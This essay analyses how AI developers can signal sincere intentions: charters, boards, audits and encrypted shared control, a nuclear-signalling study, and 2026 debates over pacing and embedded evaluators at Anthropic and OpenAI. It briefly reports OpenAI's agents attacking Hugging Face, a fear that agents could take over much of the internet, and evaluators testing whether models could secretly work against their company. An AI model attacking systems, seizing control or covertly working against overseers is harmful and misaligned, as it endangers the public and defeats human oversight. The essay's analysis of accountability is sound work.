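Companies can limit their own power in several ways. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises proposals for socially useful technology that ignore why a company would adopt it. The motive matters especially for a device meant to reveal intentions, because a company that adopts it to win support may want to drop it later.

A charter is easy to adopt and usually easy to change. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A developer that wanted sole control would hate to keep that promise. But OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, so an insincere developer could make the same promise and avoid keeping it by deciding that no project qualifies.

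A profit cap limits how much money investors can make, so it could deter people who mainly want to get rich. Someone who wanted power would lose much less, because a founder can control a company without receiving much of its profit. A cap can also be temporary, as OpenAI's was.

An outside board can directly limit a chief executive's control if it has the power to dismiss them. In November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, had co-written CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, published a month earlier. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors then left the board. The episode shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a leader and still be unable to make the dismissal last. It doesn't show that Altman was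 insincere, because a law firm later found that his conduct had not made it necessary to remove him.

Anthropic has a trust whose members can choose some of the company's directors but own no shares in it, which gives the trustees less financial reason to put profit first. But when Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

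Binding audits can expose an actor that feigns good intentions, but they don't prevent it from acting. An audit required by law is harder to escape than one under a contract, which a company may be able to end. Even an audit that a strong actor can end may give useful warning. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. An AI developer that expelled its auditors during an intelligence explosion might leave the public only a few months to respond.

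Shared control is the hardest of these measures for an insincere developer to accept. For example, a developer could encrypt its model so that it runs at scale only when organisations in three countries supply their keys. This would fail if the developer kept an unencrypted copy or could train a successor outside the arrangement. It would also create risks for a sincere developer, because more organisations could leak the model or block an urgent repair, and one of them might have ambitions of its own.

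### How observers judge intentions in practice

Even a well-designed signal is useless if its audience ignores it. Fuhrmann tested whether governments respond to costly signals from countries that could build nuclear weapons. He studied 31 countries that had at some point possessed plants able to produce material for a bomb. For each year from 1945 to 2000, he paired them with neighbours and major powers, leaving out targets that already had nuclear weapons. He then checked whether the neighbour or major power started a military dispute with the target, ranging from a threat to a war.

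Fuhrmann compared three signals: a leader publicly promising to build a bomb, a country ratifying the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a country investing heavily in nuclear electricity. He also recorded whether the leader had taken part in a rebellion, because he expected foreign governments to see former rebels as aggressive and unreliable.

After accounting for other factors, such as military power, distance and previous conflict, Fuhrmann found that promising to build a bomb, ratifying the treaty and having a large nuclear power programme had no statistically significant effect on disputes. Having a former rebel as leader still raised the probability of a dispute by 67%. The three signals seemed to work only in simple comparisons, where disputes were about twice as common after a promise to build a bomb, about 40% less common for countries that had ratified the treaty,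 and nearly 30% less common for those with large nuclear power programmes.

The result for former rebels has limits too. It disappeared when Fuhrmann looked only at countries that were already rivals, perhaps because a rival expects the worst whoever is in charge. When he counted only attacks on nuclear sites and serious plans for them, his initial rules excluded 21 of the 40 cases. The link with former rebels became significant only after he changed the rules to include some of the excluded cases.

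Fuhrmann's study is a draft for a 2015 conference, and it measures disputes rather than beliefs. A government might believe another country's peaceful promises and still quarrel with it over fishing rights. The study also can't rule out that signals matter, because its figures for the treaty are compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of a dispute to a 60% rise. It is still a useful warning that an audience may judge actors more by who they are than by what they have given up. Fuhrmann recalls that in 2001 George W. Bush looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and found him trustworthy. That impression required no sacrifice from Putin and was a poor guide to what he would do.

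People will probably judge AI companies the same way. They may see a new safety measure as proof of good intentions or as publicity, depending on whether they already trust the chief executive. The calls to slow down in September 2026 drew both reactions.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, both signed, but the signatories had different aims. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing progress might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

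On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with access much like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever others did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. Anthropic could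 remove sensitive information from their findings, but could not remove anything merely because it was unfavourable.

Altman said he agreed about pacing and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorsed the argument without committing him to a policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

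### What the companies did next

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described a lasting arrangement, but Anthropic still had to choose the evaluators and settle how they would work. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it could lose other income if it offended Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

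METR published a separate review of Anthropic on 5 November. The review, which began before Amodei's pledge, drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the full explanation was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to check.

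Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing passages included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish's reason may well be sincere, but a company that wanted to hide its lead would give the same one. Outsiders have to rely on METR, which saw the full evidence, to say whether the cuts distorted its report.

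The pledge came into question at OpenAI in October, when the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If that is true, evaluators could lose some of their best sources even if the dismissals were justified.

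On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still widen access.

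Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The confirmation rule reasonably protects against rumours, but it makes conversations, often the best evidence of purpose, harder to use.

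Apollo's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, which is a different question from what the company's leaders plan to do with obedient models. Anthropic's proposed evaluators would also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Even so, a company could pass every safety test while its directors planned to use the model to gain control of an industry or a government.

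### Two readings of the same conduct

People who think Amodei is sincere can point out that he has warned about AI's dangers for years. His pledge went further than the law required and came before any rival's. He also acknowledged a weakness in Anthropic's own reports, which is that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A company that only wanted to look safe could have published more of those reports and kept outsiders away from its staff.

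Anthropic's faster progress is compatible with this reading. Much of the work METR measured came before the September essay, and Amodei had never promised to slow down alone. He may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still believe, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it dropped its pledge to pause, that his own company should continue until the others agree.

One reason to read Amodei's essay as strategic is its timing. He published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly wanted a valuation of $2 trillion. His warning could attract investors, as critics of AI hype would expect. METR's finding may have had the same effect, since investors often like to hear that a company is moving faster. Quartz had already described Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly a positioning statement.

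A coordinated slowdown could also protect companies that are already ahead. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the proposal easier for both sincere and insincere companies to accept. Infobae observes that Anthropic had committed only to being watched, while any real slowing depended on other companies or governments. By the separation condition, outsiders can learn almost nothing about the leaders' motives from their support for a slowdown that would barely hurt them.

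In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI could improve itself without people. Amodei said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily. If the law passed, it would be better evidence of sincerity than a pledge, because Anthropic couldn't cancel it alone. Supporting a bill that may never pass commits the company to much less. Large companies can also afford to follow rules that would ruin a small competitor, although Amodei might want the rules even if they gave Anthropic no such advantage.

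He also described how Anthropic tries to make responsible behaviour commercially worthwhile. When a recruit joins because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies often become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, the strategy can make AI safer even when the other companies care only about recruitment. But the better it works, the less a company's good behaviour reveals about its motives, because sincere and insincere companies both have a commercial reason to behave well.

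Anthropic's and OpenAI's conduct since September is consistent with both sincere and feigned good intentions. It is better evidence than their pledges alone, since each company has shown outsiders information it could have kept private. But both companies can stop admitting evaluators, and neither has given up the means to control its most capable models. OpenAI will have to decide whether to extend Apollo's access after four months, perhaps after an embarrassing report. If it extends that access and gives the evaluators a right to stay that it can't cancel, a company feigning good intentions would find its example much harder to copy. Anthropic could do the same by giving METR, or another evaluator with no commercial stake in the company, a permanent right to publish.
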